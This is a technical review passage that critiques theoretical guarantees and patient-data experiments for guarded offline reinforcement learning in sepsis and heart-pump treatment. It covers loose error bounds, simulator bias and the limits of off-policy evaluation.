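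If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 5 percent, the corollary gives 90 percent. The 5 percent for $\beta$ applies to each patient separately, while the 5 percent for $\delta$ is the chance that the dataset produced a faulty guardian, which would then be faulty for every patient. The remaining 10 percent is therefore not the share of patients who leave the region.

Theorem 2 moves from where the policy goes to how well the model predicts its results. Take any reward or cost that lies between 0 and $M$ at each step, and let $\hat V$ be its total value in the learned model and $V$ its true value. With probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$,

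$$|\hat V - V| \le \varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H$$

where

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{M(\gamma-\gamma^{H+2})\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(h^{\zeta} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_H = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The model error $\varepsilon_k$ comes from estimating the transition probabilities by kernel density estimation with bandwidth $h$, from $N$ records, each with $n$ state features and $m$ action numbers. The exponent $\zeta$, at most 1, describes how smooth the true densities are, and $C$ is a constant that depends on those densities. The tail term $\varepsilon_H$ covers the steps after $H$, where Corollary 1 no longer applies and the proof allows the model to be completely wrong.

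Theorem 3 uses these errors as a safety margin. If the optimiser works with cost limits tightened by at least $\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H$, plus an allowance for its own error, the resulting policy should meet the original limits in reality and earn close to the best possible reward.

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| The guardian accepts only pairs in the true region | Corollary 1, through Theorem 1 |
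| Meeting the OOD budget keeps the chance of leaving below $\beta$ | Corollary 1, through Lemma 1 |
| The density of pairs is at least $f_{\min}$ throughout the region | Theorem 2, where $C$ grows with $1/f_{\min}$ |
| The densities are smooth and fall off exponentially | Theorem 2, through $h^\zeta$ and $C$ |
| The records are independent, and the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough as they accumulate | Theorem 2, through the square root |
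| Reward and costs are known, bounded functions of state and action | Theorem 2, through $M$ |
| The optimiser comes close to the tightened limits and the best reward | Theorem 3 |

### A tail term larger than any possible value

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 20$, the tail term is about $8{,}178M$. A policy that earned the maximum at every step forever would have a value of only $100M$, so the predicted and true values cannot differ by more than that. The tail term in Theorem 2 is therefore about 82 times the largest possible error. The table gives the same comparison for three discount factors, with $M = 1$.

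| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Tail term at $H = 20$ | OOD budget for a 5% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8,178 | 0.041 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 980,000 | 0.049 |

The chance constraint favours a $\gamma$ close to 1, as the corrected budget $\beta\gamma^H$ in the last column shows. The tail term favours a smaller $\gamma$, and at $H = 20$ it drops below the largest possible value only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.89.

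Yan and colleagues write that a large dataset and a conservative OOD budget make the tail term negligible, but neither dataset size nor the budget appears in the term's formula. For a given $\gamma$, only a longer horizon reduces it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon must reach $H = 917$ before the term falls below the maximum reward of one step. With one decision every four hours, that is about 153 days of treatment, while the sepsis records cover at most 20 steps. A stricter budget can support a longer horizon, but limiting the chance of going out of distribution within 917 steps to 5 percent would require a budget of about 0.000005.

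Much of this excess comes from the proof. Rewards after step $H$ can add at most $\gamma^{H+1}M/(1-\gamma)$ to either value, and therefore to the difference between them. This is $81M$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $1.1M$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. If treatment always ends by step $H$, there are no later rewards and the tail term disappears.

### How much data the model error needs

The sepsis task has 13 state features and 2 action numbers, so the exponent $2n+m$ is 28. Yan and colleagues do not report a bandwidth. Suppose they scaled every measurement to a standard deviation of 1 and chose $h = 0.5$. Each of the 28 dimensions then multiplies $N$ by 0.5, so $Nh^{2n+m}$ is only about 0.0014 even if $N$ is 378,460, the most records the dataset can hold. At $\delta = 0.05$, the square root in $\varepsilon_k$ is about 46. With only the 60 percent of records used for training, it is about 60.

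In the proof, $C$ times the bracket is an upper bound on the total difference between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. That difference is never more than 2, so when the bracket is 46, the bound is informative only if $C$ is below about 0.04. $C$ is unknown because it depends on the true densities.

A wider bandwidth shrinks the bracket, but if $\zeta = 1$ its minimum is still about 0.86, at $h \approx 0.81$. Most of that is $h^\zeta$, the error from averaging over patients who are not very similar. Even with the best bandwidth for each dataset size, the bracket shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/30}$, so halving it takes about a billion ($2^{30}$) times as many records.

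The model error vanishes with unlimited data, but only under a stronger condition than the one in Theorem 2. The theorem requires $Nh^{n+m}$ to grow without limit, whereas the square root goes to zero only if $Nh^{2n+m}$ grows without limit. In the sepsis task, a bandwidth $h$ that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/20}$ satisfies the theorem's condition, but the square root still grows without limit.

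Theorem 2 therefore shows what the error depends on and how the model error behaves in the limit with a suitable bandwidth, but it does not give a usable bound for a dataset of this size.

### A simpler bound from the same proof

Yan and colleagues begin their proof by adapting the identity behind MOPO's penalty. This identity sums the model's errors over the state-action pairs the policy visits in the learned model. The OOD budget limits visits to out-of-distribution pairs in that same model, so they don't need to know which pairs the policy visits in the real environment.

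Suppose that, at every accepted pair, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. At rejected pairs, let the model be completely wrong. The identity then gives

$$|\hat V - V| \le \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + V_{\hat g,\hat T}^{\pi}\right)$$

where $V_{\hat g,\hat T}^{\pi}$ is the OOD cost. This bound needs no horizon, no chance constraint and no tail term.

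It also avoids a confusion in Theorem 2, which includes $\beta$ in the probability that the bound fails. A policy's value is an average over all patients, including those who leave the region. If 5 percent leave, their outcomes are certain to affect the average, so their contribution belongs in the size of the error.

With an OOD budget of 0.05, the simpler bound gives these errors as a share of the largest possible value:

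| Model error $\epsilon$ at accepted pairs | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 15% |
| 1% | 13.5% | Over 100% |

The bound holds even though optimisers tend to choose policies whose values the model overestimates, because $\epsilon$ applies to all accepted pairs at once. For the same reason, one badly predicted pair that the guardian accepts by mistake is enough to invalidate the bound.

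### True safety and near-optimality

Yan and colleagues give no proof of Theorem 3. The safety half takes one line if $\varepsilon_s$ is the most by which the policy's estimated cost exceeds its tightened limit. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the amount of tightening, with $\bar\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H$. Then

$$V_{c_j} \le \hat V_{c_j} + \varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H \le (\bar c_j - \bar\varepsilon) + \varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_H \le \bar c_j$$

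Their definition of an "$\varepsilon_s$-safe" policy is different and looks like a mistake. It requires the largest distance between an estimated cost and its limit, above or below, to be at least $\varepsilon_s$, so a policy with an estimated cost far above its limit would qualify.

Even with the definition corrected, the theorem covers no policy at $H = 20$ for either discount factor. The paper sets each cost limit between zero and the maximum cost of a single step. Subtracting 8,178 or even 12 times that maximum leaves a negative limit, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative.

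The simpler bound allows a margin in some cases. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with an OOD budget of 0.05 and a model error of 0.1 percent, the margin is 0.54 of one step's maximum cost, so a limit of 0.8 would tighten to 0.26. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even with a perfect model, the OOD budget would have to be below about 0.01 to leave a positive limit.

The other half of Theorem 3 compares the policy's reward with the best reward in the true problem, which has no OOD constraint. The claimed bound can hold only if the best policy, or one nearly as good, meets the OOD budget and the model's estimated cost limits. If a drug nobody has prescribed would save every patient, for example, the best policy uses it, but a guarded policy cannot, however many records of the old treatments the hospital collects.

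In their conference abstract, Yan and colleagues describe the result as performance "close to the best possible policy supported by the data". That weaker claim is the one this line of proof could establish, but the claim still omits the reward lost to the safety margin. Theorem 3 includes that loss in $\varepsilon_r$, the gap in predicted reward between the chosen policy and the best one under the original limits, so a wider margin can make $\varepsilon_r$ larger.

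### Do patient records fit the assumptions?

The density floor $f_{\min}$ excludes pairs where dividing by a tiny density would magnify any error. Halving $f_{\min}$ doubles the bound on the model error. Yan and colleagues assume that all the data come from the in-distribution region, where the density is at least $f_{\min}$, but also that the density is continuous and falls off exponentially. These assumptions conflict, because a continuous density that falls towards zero must pass through every value between $f_{\min}$ and zero, so some data must lie below the floor. The natural fix is to define the region as the pairs above the floor and accept that it leaves out some of the data. The guardian's threshold then has to exclude pairs below a floor in the true density, which nobody can observe directly.

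Smoothness allows the model to learn about one patient from similar ones. This fails wherever a small change in the patient causes an abrupt change in the response, because the estimate averages across the jump. A more basic problem with the sepsis data is that the recorded transitions have no density over the full 28-dimensional space. Age, gender and readmission status stay the same from one step to the next, and another feature is the ratio of two others, so the transitions lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

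Removing the redundant numbers fixes that part of the problem and leaves 23 dimensions. Halving the error then takes about 34 million times as many records, instead of a billion times as many. If the remaining measurements are strongly related, the effective number of dimensions could be lower still. With 10, halving the error would take about 4,100 times as many records. Yes-or-no features such as mechanical ventilation have no density either, so the model would need a separate estimate for each combination of them, based on fewer records.

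Successive records of one patient are not independent, which matters here as it did for Theorem 1. If each of the 18,923 hospital stays counts as one sample, the square root at $h = 0.5$ rises from 46 to about 206. That is probably too high, since 20 records of a patient contain more information than one, but the theorem can't be used to calculate a value in between.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the reward is a known, bounded function of state and action. For sepsis, the reward is 1 divided by an organ failure score that runs from 0 to 24, so it is unbounded unless the program treats a score of 0 separately. The state also does not fully determine the reward, because one of the six organ systems in the score is blood clotting, which none of the 13 features measures. The oxygen cost fits the assumption better because oxygen saturation is one of the features.

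Yan and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for estimated rewards, which has a third error term. This term depends on the largest uncertainty of the reward estimate within the region. They suggest approximating it by the largest uncertainty at the training points, but uncertainty is usually lowest there, so the approximation is likely to be too small.

The experiments also replaced the kernel density model of transitions with a nearest-neighbour model. Yan and colleagues argue that their results extend to any method that converges to the truth with unlimited data. That may preserve the result in the limit, but a guarantee for a finite dataset would need a new error bound for the nearest-neighbour model.

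### Does density imply accuracy?

Yan and colleagues try to derive the model's accuracy from smoothness and the density floor. Tumay and colleagues assume it directly in the theory behind CORMPO, their method for heart pumps. Let $u_+(s,a)$ be how far the logarithm of a pair's density falls below the threshold, or zero if the pair is above it. They assume that some constants $C_T$ and $\epsilon_0$ satisfy

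$$d\bigl(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\bigr) \le C_T\, u_+(s,a) + \epsilon_0$$

for every pair, where $d$ is the total difference between the predicted and true distributions of the next state.

In the published abstract, Tumay and colleagues call their assumptions mild. This one is mild only if $\epsilon_0$ can be large. Since $d$ never exceeds 2, the inequality always holds with $\epsilon_0 = 2$, but the guarantee is then empty. Their value bound subtracts

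$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\epsilon_0}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from the penalised return predicted by the model, along with a term for the density bonus. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, this is $9{,}900\,\epsilon_0$. An $\epsilon_0$ of just 0.01 costs 99, about half of the whole range of possible returns, which runs from −100 to 100.

A small $\epsilon_0$ is a strong claim because it has to cover every pair above the threshold. In the ten-episode version of the dose example, the same error limit applies to "hold" at level 5, which has two or three records, as to a pair with thousands. Tumay and colleagues attribute $\epsilon_0$ to the design of the neural network, so the formula has no term for errors caused by too little data above the threshold.

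They defend the assumption by arguing that dense regions contain more samples and therefore have smaller errors. They are right about the direction, and their own model provides some support. Its average prediction error was 4.9 when the pump level stayed the same, the usual case, and 7.5 when the level changed. However, changes in pump level may also be harder to predict for reasons other than rarity. The formal bound in their appendix does not establish the assumption, because it limits the error in a policy's total value, whereas the assumption concerns individual pairs. The bound also repeats the tail term from Theorem 2.

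Estimating a probability accurately can take many records. With 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimated probability of one outcome at 43 percentage points for 10 independent records and 4.3 points for 1,000. Getting within 0.1 points, the third row of the earlier table, takes about 1.8 million records of a single pair. Harms that never appear in the data require fewer records, since about 3,700 without a case are enough to put the upper end of the usual 95 percent interval at 0.1 percent.

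The best argument for the assumption is that a smooth model can do better than separate counts by combining data from similar pairs. It doesn't need many records of each pair, but its accuracy depends on treating the right pairs as similar. For heart pumps, each sample has 72 readings and a pump level, and the training set has 13,399 samples, so the density estimate also depends heavily on which samples are treated as similar.

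Tumay and colleagues also compare CORMPO's policy with the best policy whose expected total of $u_+$ stays under a chosen limit. The loss in this second bound includes $\epsilon_0$ again. They subtract that part once, but a full derivation would subtract it twice. The loss also includes the largest bonus that CORMPO gives for high density. If the densest pair has ten times the threshold density, this bonus alone adds about $22{,}800\,C_T$ to the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is then informative only if $C_T$ is below about 0.009, but nobody has estimated $C_T$. Without the bonus, the assumption about $\epsilon_0$ would be the main weakness.

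### Comparing with the best well-supported policy

Liu and colleagues promise less, and their result fits the idea of a guardian better. They compare their learned policy with any policy whose discounted share of visits to poorly covered pairs is at most $\epsilon_\zeta$. If the learner can represent all the values and policies it needs, and trains for long enough, the learned policy's true value falls short by at most about

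$$\frac{K\,C_b\,V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{6\,C_b\,V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\mu}{(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{V_{\max}\,\epsilon_\zeta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $K$ is an unspecified constant, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $n$ is the number of records, and $|F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of value functions and policies the learner can choose from. The error in the density estimate is $\epsilon_\mu$. The constant $C_b$ is $U/b$, where $b$ is the density threshold and $U$ is the highest density that any policy can give a pair at a single step.

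The last term is $V_{\max}$ times the comparison policy's OOD cost, so an OOD cost of 0.05 makes it 5 percent of $V_{\max}$. It is almost the same as the OOD term in the simpler bound above. This bound applies to the real environment and does not involve a learned model.

Earlier theory usually required the data to cover every possible policy. Liu and colleagues object that one absurd policy can make the resulting bound useless, even if good policies are well covered. In the dose example, a policy that always raises the dose is certain to make its last raise at level 9. That pair of level and action makes up about one in 95,000 recorded decisions, so the older constant is about 95,000. With a threshold of 10 records in 100,000, $C_b$ is 10,000. If treatment lasted 20 decisions instead of ten, the older constant would be about 1.8 billion and $C_b$ only 20,000.

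The bounds are still far too large for practical use. With 378,460 records and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt n)$ is about 1,600 before multiplying by $C_b$. The requirement on the density estimate is even harder to meet, since with $C_b = 10{,}000$ its error must be below about $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ just to keep the second term under $V_{\max}$. These are worst-case bounds, and a real task may be much easier, but a hospital cannot use the theorem to determine whether its own task is.

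The condition on what the learner can represent is also demanding. The learner's set of value functions must contain a close match to the result of applying the filtered update to any member of the set. A larger neural network does not necessarily help, because it adds value functions whose updates the set must also match. Liu and colleagues allow for imperfect matches by adding an error term, which they also multiply by $C_b/(1-\gamma)^3$.

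Liu and colleagues' bound can also guarantee improvement over the clinicians, but only if the clinicians rarely visit poorly covered pairs. If the clinicians' OOD cost is about 0.9, as in the earlier budget example, the last term alone allows the learned policy to perform worse than they do by as much as 90 percent of $V_{\max}$. For small, discrete problems, Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold low enough to accept every pair the clinicians use. That makes $C_b$ larger, so the guarantee needs more data. Liu and colleagues also caution that no offline learning method at the time gave a sharp confidence interval for its policy's performance.

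## What the tests on patient data show

The theoretical bounds are too loose to certify a policy learned from a hospital's records, so the evidence for using guardians in practice comes from experiments. Yan and colleagues tested theirs on sepsis records, and Tumay and colleagues tested their density penalty on records of heart pump patients. Both groups used simulators learned from data to estimate how patients would have fared under the resulting policies, and neither treated a patient with them. The results therefore depend on the simulators as well as on the guardians.

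### The sepsis experiment

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays from a single hospital system. They cover 18,923 stays, each from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps. At each step, the policy sets a continuous dose of fluid and another of vasopressor.

Yan and colleagues trained four algorithms with and without a guardian. Two were CQL and an earlier variant, CCQL. The other two, TRPO and CPO, trained in a simulator. TRPO only maximises reward, while CPO also had to stay within limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output. The team ran everything five times, each time with a different random seed and a different split of patients into training, validation and test sets.

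| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Escalation | Estimated mortality | Vasopressor change | Fluid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% | 4.18 | 543 |
| CQL, guarded | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% | 3.13 | 151 |
| CCQL | 82.7% | 3.9% | 4.81% | 3.74 | 460 |
| CCQL, guarded | 82.7% | 30.2% | 5.17% | 3.23 | 273 |
| TRPO | 0.004% | 2.5% | None | 48.1 | 167,000 |
| TRPO, guarded | 57.1% | 36.9% | 2.32% | 1.24 | 985 |
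| CPO | 0.004% | 49.6% | None | 50.5 | 49,200 |
| CPO, guarded | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% | 4.34 | 647 |
| Clinicians | | | 6.32% | 4.34 | 648 |

Agreement is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses fall within a set distance of the clinicians'. Escalation is the share of steps with low oxygen or low urine output at which the policy increases treatment. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who die before the simulation ends. The last two columns give the average change in dose from one step to the next, which is ideally close to the clinicians' figure.

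The guardian made the most difference to TRPO and CPO. Without it, they matched the clinicians in about 4 of every 100,000 decisions, and their simulated patients were too unstable to give a mortality estimate. CPO's fluid dose changed by an average of 49,200 units per step, compared with 648 for the clinicians. If the units are millilitres, as the clinicians' figure suggests, that is a change of about 49 litres every four hours. With a guardian, both methods agreed with the clinicians more than half the time. Guarded CPO's estimated mortality was 78 percent lower than the clinicians', and its total reward was 51 percent higher.

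Higher agreement shows that the guardian restrained the policy as intended, but it is weak evidence of whether patients would benefit. The reward is also hard to interpret, because it is 1 divided by the organ failure score. Lowering a score from 3 to 2 adds 0.167 per step, while going from 12 to 8 adds only 0.042. A 51 percent increase in reward could therefore come mostly from patients who were not very ill.

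The mortality estimate covers only 20 steps, or about three days, so a treatment that only delayed deaths beyond the third day would look like a success. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar group of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database, of whom 21 percent died within 90 days of admission. Yan and colleagues don't explain whether the clinicians' 6.32 percent comes from the simulator or from recorded deaths. If it comes from recorded deaths, any underestimate of mortality by the simulator counts as a benefit of the policy.

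### Reading the table against the text

Yan and colleagues' table contradicts the claim in their appendix that guarded methods outperform their counterparts "across all metrics". Only CQL and CCQL have mortality estimates both with and without a guardian, and the guardian raised both, from 4.86 to 5.53 percent for CQL and from 4.81 to 5.17 percent for CCQL. Each increase is slightly larger than the standard deviation between the unguarded runs. The guardian also left CCQL's agreement unchanged, lowered CPO's escalation rate and moved the dose changes of both CQL variants further from the clinicians'.

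Estimated mortality may have been higher because the guardian removed effective treatments, or because it removed unfamiliar ones that the simulator wrongly rated as effective. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the higher estimates don't prove that the guardian would harm patients.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an OOD budget. Only guarded CPO treats the OOD cost as a constraint. Guarded CQL replaces the value of a rejected next pair with a large negative number, and guarded TRPO gives rejected pairs a large negative reward. Guarded CPO had lower estimated mortality than guarded TRPO, but it also had oxygen and urine limits, which guarded TRPO lacked. A fairer comparison would run CPO twice with the same safety limits, once with an OOD budget and once with a penalty tuned to give the same OOD cost.

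Yan and colleagues plot the states that each policy visits in the simulator as evidence that guarded policies stay in-distribution. With every seed, the guarded policies' states lie close to the recorded ones, while the unguarded policies' states spread beyond them. This consistency is encouraging, but the plots reduce 13 features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together and can distort longer distances. The plots also omit the actions, although the guardian evaluates states and actions together. The share of visited state-action pairs that the guardian rejects would be a more direct measure.

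### Scoring a policy in the model it trained in

Yan and colleagues scored every policy in a nearest-neighbour model of the complete dataset, including the test patients. They also trained TRPO and CPO in a nearest-neighbour model. The appendix describes this training model in one place as fitted to the training data, but in another as the same one used for scoring.

Either arrangement favours the policies that trained in the simulator. In the earlier example of ten worthless options with noisy estimates, the best-looking option appears to be worth about 1.5, and scoring it in the same model gives 1.5 again. If each estimate is an average over records and the learner trained on 60 percent of them, a model of the complete dataset still scores that option at about 0.9. Only a model fitted to other patients would score it at zero on average. CQL never trained in a simulator, so this advantage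 may explain part of guarded CPO's lead over it.

The results for unguarded CPO are a more direct reason to doubt the simulator. CPO's fluid doses swung enormously, yet the simulator showed fewer states with low oxygen or urine output under CPO than under the clinicians. A nearest-neighbour model can produce this result because it predicts the effect of an impossible dose from the outcomes of real patients who received a possible one.

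The 13 features that describe the simulated patients also leave out blood pressure, even though vasopressors are meant to raise it. Clinicians give more of the drug to patients whose pressure is falling, so a model without that measurement can't separate the drug's effect from the reason for giving it.

### The heart-pump experiment

Tumay and colleagues had records of 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each. Their policies choose one of eight pump levels every hour. To score the policies, they built a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts a patient's next hour from the previous hour and the chosen pump level. They ran each policy for 1,000 six-hour episodes in the twin and averaged the results over five seeds. They compared CORMPO with imitation and MOPO, and also with MBPO, which trains in a learned model without any penalty, and SVR, which lowers the value of unsupported actions.

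| Policy | Physiological reward | Abrupt level changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| CORMPO, neural density estimate | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.155 |

CORMPO had the highest reward and the fewest abrupt changes, and only imitation scored higher for weaning. Its reward was 0.157 higher than SVR's, but that gap is about as large as the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.106 for CORMPO and 0.152 for SVR. The advantage also depends on the choice of density estimate, since CORMPO's reward fell below both SVR's and the clinicians' when Tumay and colleagues replaced the kernel density estimate with a neural one.

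In their abstract, Tumay and colleagues report a reward 28 percent higher than that of the baselines. This percentage means little because they standardised the reward, which makes zero an average score, and a different zero point would give a different percentage. Each hour's reward lies between −2 and 2, and their worst example scores −12, which suggests that the reported figures are six-hour totals. If so, CORMPO's lead over the clinicians is about 0.02 standard deviations per hour. The abstract also reports an 82.6 percent improvement in clinical metrics, which is the reduction in abrupt changes on synthetic data. The reduction on patient data was 73 percent.

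The density penalty was also very weak in the patient experiment. Its weight was 0.005, so the reward for a pair with a hundredth of the threshold density fell by only 0.023. Another term, which penalised abrupt changes in pump level, had a much larger weight of 1. Some pairs may be so far from the data that even the weak penalty matters, but the results don't show how much of CORMPO's advantage comes from the density penalty.

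The noise test on synthetic data has a similar problem. CORMPO's reward fell by only 0.08 percent with noise, while MOPO's fell by 10.6 percent, but CORMPO used different settings in the two conditions. It had a density weight of 0.005 and both clinical terms on clean data, and a weight of 0.08 and neither term on noisy data. The test therefore compares two differently tuned versions of CORMPO. Tumay and colleagues chose these settings by comparing scores in the twin, and they also used the twin for the final scores.

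Tumay and colleagues tested the twin by replaying the clinicians' decisions in it. The predicted rewards were mostly higher than the recorded ones, by up to 60 percent. The clinicians' score in the table also comes from the twin, so an overestimate that is equal for every policy cancels out of the comparison, but one that is specific to particular pump levels does not. The team also mentions that the network learns to "cheat" by copying recorded heart cycles into its forecasts. If the final twin still does this, it will underestimate how much patients respond to a change in pump level, and may make lowering the level look safer than it is.

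They give two reasons for using a simulator. First, physicians want to see what would happen to a patient at each pump level, and importance sampling, the main alternative, does not forecast this. Second, importance sampling is unreliable where records are sparse, and it requires the clinicians' action probabilities, which are hardest to estimate in those same regions. Both reasons are sound, although the second shows only that importance sampling is poor. They leave combining the two approaches to future work.

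### What records can reveal about a new policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that a different policy produced. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, groups the methods into three kinds. Direct methods predict outcomes, importance sampling reweights recorded outcomes, and doubly robust methods combine the two. *Beyond Prediction* also finds that evaluation remains largely inconsistent across studies.

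Importance sampling gives each recorded patient the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the clinicians'. If the new policy always picks a single action in each state, a patient counts only if every recorded decision matches it. With enough data, this gives the right answer without a model of the patient, provided that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

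A policy that stays in-distribution may still match too few recorded patients. In the dose example, a policy that raises the dose eight times and then holds it twice visits only pairs that the guardian accepts. A patient follows that sequence with probability $0.4^8 \times 0.6^2$, so only about 2.4 of the 10,000 recorded patients would match.

Gottesman and colleagues measured how severe this problem is for sepsis. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy at every step. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 time steps, against 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients. Under one version of importance sampling, never treating anyone scored as the best policy, because the patients who had received neither drug were already less ill.

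A guardian can help importance sampling by keeping a policy closer to clinicians' decisions. If the sepsis policies' agreement with clinicians were independent from step to step and every stay had 20 steps, about 33 of the roughly 3,785 test patients would match unguarded CQL throughout, and about 562 would match guarded CQL. Guarded CPO agrees with clinicians only 54.9 percent of the time, so the expected number of matches is 0.02. The real numbers would differ because agreement varies between patients, but importance sampling could hardly check guarded CPO, the policy with the best simulated mortality.

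Model-based estimates vary less but tend to be too high. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, with discounting. The clinicians' policy scored about 30 on this scale, while the model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70. A score of 50 would already require that nobody die, and 70 would also require cutting the average stay from 13 steps to about seven. Adding a model to importance sampling made the estimates vary less but introduced some of the model's upward bias.

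*EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a simulated patient, argues that neither approach is enough alone and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. That is reasonable unless the two share an error. If the records omit the reason for a treatment, for example, both will be wrong in the same direction.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, shows how this can happen in a registry of 129,000 patients. Importance sampling was unusable because its effective sample size was 0.21 percent. The study instead used fitted Q evaluation, which learns the value of a fixed policy rather than searching for a better one. It estimated a small, barely statistically significant improvement over current treatment (p = 0.048). Reading the value directly from the learner's own estimates gave figures 5 to 131 times larger.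 The paper also examines whether the small gain from fitted Q evaluation reflects better treatment or confounding built into the reward.

Some researchers instead compare the doses patients received with the doses the policy recommends, and count it in the policy's favour if patients survived more often when the two were close. Gottesman and colleagues found that random treatment and no treatment produced much the same pattern as their learned policy, since sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses a related score, the survival rate among patients whose doses differ least from the policy's. A policy of never treating could also score well, because the patients whose doses are closest to zero are the least ill.

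Another option is to design policies that are easier to evaluate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that policies that maximise value drift towards treatments that can't be verified from the records. The paper's policy has an explicit formula for the probability of each treatment, which importance sampling needs.

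### How a simulator fills the gaps

Every simulator needs a rule for treatments that the data hardly cover. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much that rule matters in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III. The benchmark has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, and it estimates outcomes only for the 2,238 state-treatment pairs with more than 20 records. By default, it gives any other treatment the average outcome of the well-recorded treatments in that state. An alternative rule assumes that the patient dies.

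Choosing treatments at random gives a survival rate of 78 percent under the averaging rule and 1 percent under the death rule. The clinicians' policy also scores 78 percent under the averaging rule, but it falls to 42 percent under the death rule because it uses at least one poorly recorded treatment in 48 percent of episodes. The rule also changes the apparent benefit of staying within the data. A version of BCQ restricted to well-recorded treatments has a survival rate of 80.3 percent under either rule, while the unrestricted version scores 80.2 percent under the averaging rule and 70.5 percent under the death rule. The restriction therefore appears to raise survival by 0.1 percentage points under the averaging rule and 9.8 points under the death rule.

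Alif and colleagues recommend reporting survival as a range. The death rule gives the lower limit without further assumptions, and the averaging rule gives the upper limit if rare treatments are no better than the average of the usual ones. Without that assumption, unrestricted BCQ's survival rate could be as high as 83.8 percent, so the data can't establish that the restriction helps. Among comparisons where the rule matters, only 6.6 percent had a clear winner without the assumption.

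These benchmarks also can't measure the benefit lost when a guardian rules out a better but rarely used treatment. Under both rules, the best well-recorded treatment in a state is always at least as good as any rare one, so restricting the policy never rules out the best option. In a real hospital, the best treatment might be one that clinicians seldom use.

### Separating the guardian's benefit from the evaluator's bias

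Let $V_g$ and $V_u$ be the true values of a guarded and an unguarded policy, and let hats mark an evaluator's estimates. The benefit that a study reports is then

$$\hat V_g - \hat V_u = (V_g - V_u) + \left[(\hat V_g - V_g) - (\hat V_u - V_u)\right]$$

The first bracket on the right is the guardian's real benefit, and the second is the difference between the evaluator's errors. In the dose example, the model predicts a value of 10 for always raising the dose and 8 for stopping at level 8. Suppose the true values are 4 and 8, because level 9 is harmful. The guardian's real benefit is then 4, but the evaluator's estimate is a loss of 2. Such errors could explain the sepsis study's higher mortality estimates for guarded CQL.

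Measuring the two parts separately requires a simulator whose true dynamics are known to the researchers but hidden from the learner. A suitable test would go as follows:

1. Generate records with a simulated clinician who rarely uses some treatments, including at least one that works well.
2. Train the same optimiser without a guardian, with a reward penalty and with an OOD budget. Keep the other safety limits the same, and tune the penalty so that it gives the same OOD cost as the budget.
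3. Score each policy in a model learned from the records and again in the true simulator.
4. Repeat with many generated datasets, and with evaluators fitted to separate patients as well as to the learner's own.

Alif and colleagues ran much of this test for other offline methods, using a simplified sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they gave the benchmark the true probabilities for well-recorded treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons that could be decided from their ranges was wrong. With probabilities estimated from records, 10.6 percent were wrong. In one setting, with 2,000 episodes and a minimum of five records per pair, six methods used only accepted treatments. Five of them appeared to beat the sixth in a total of 89 comparisons, and all 89 results were false. Using only accepted pairs did not protect these comparisons from errors in the estimates for those pairs.

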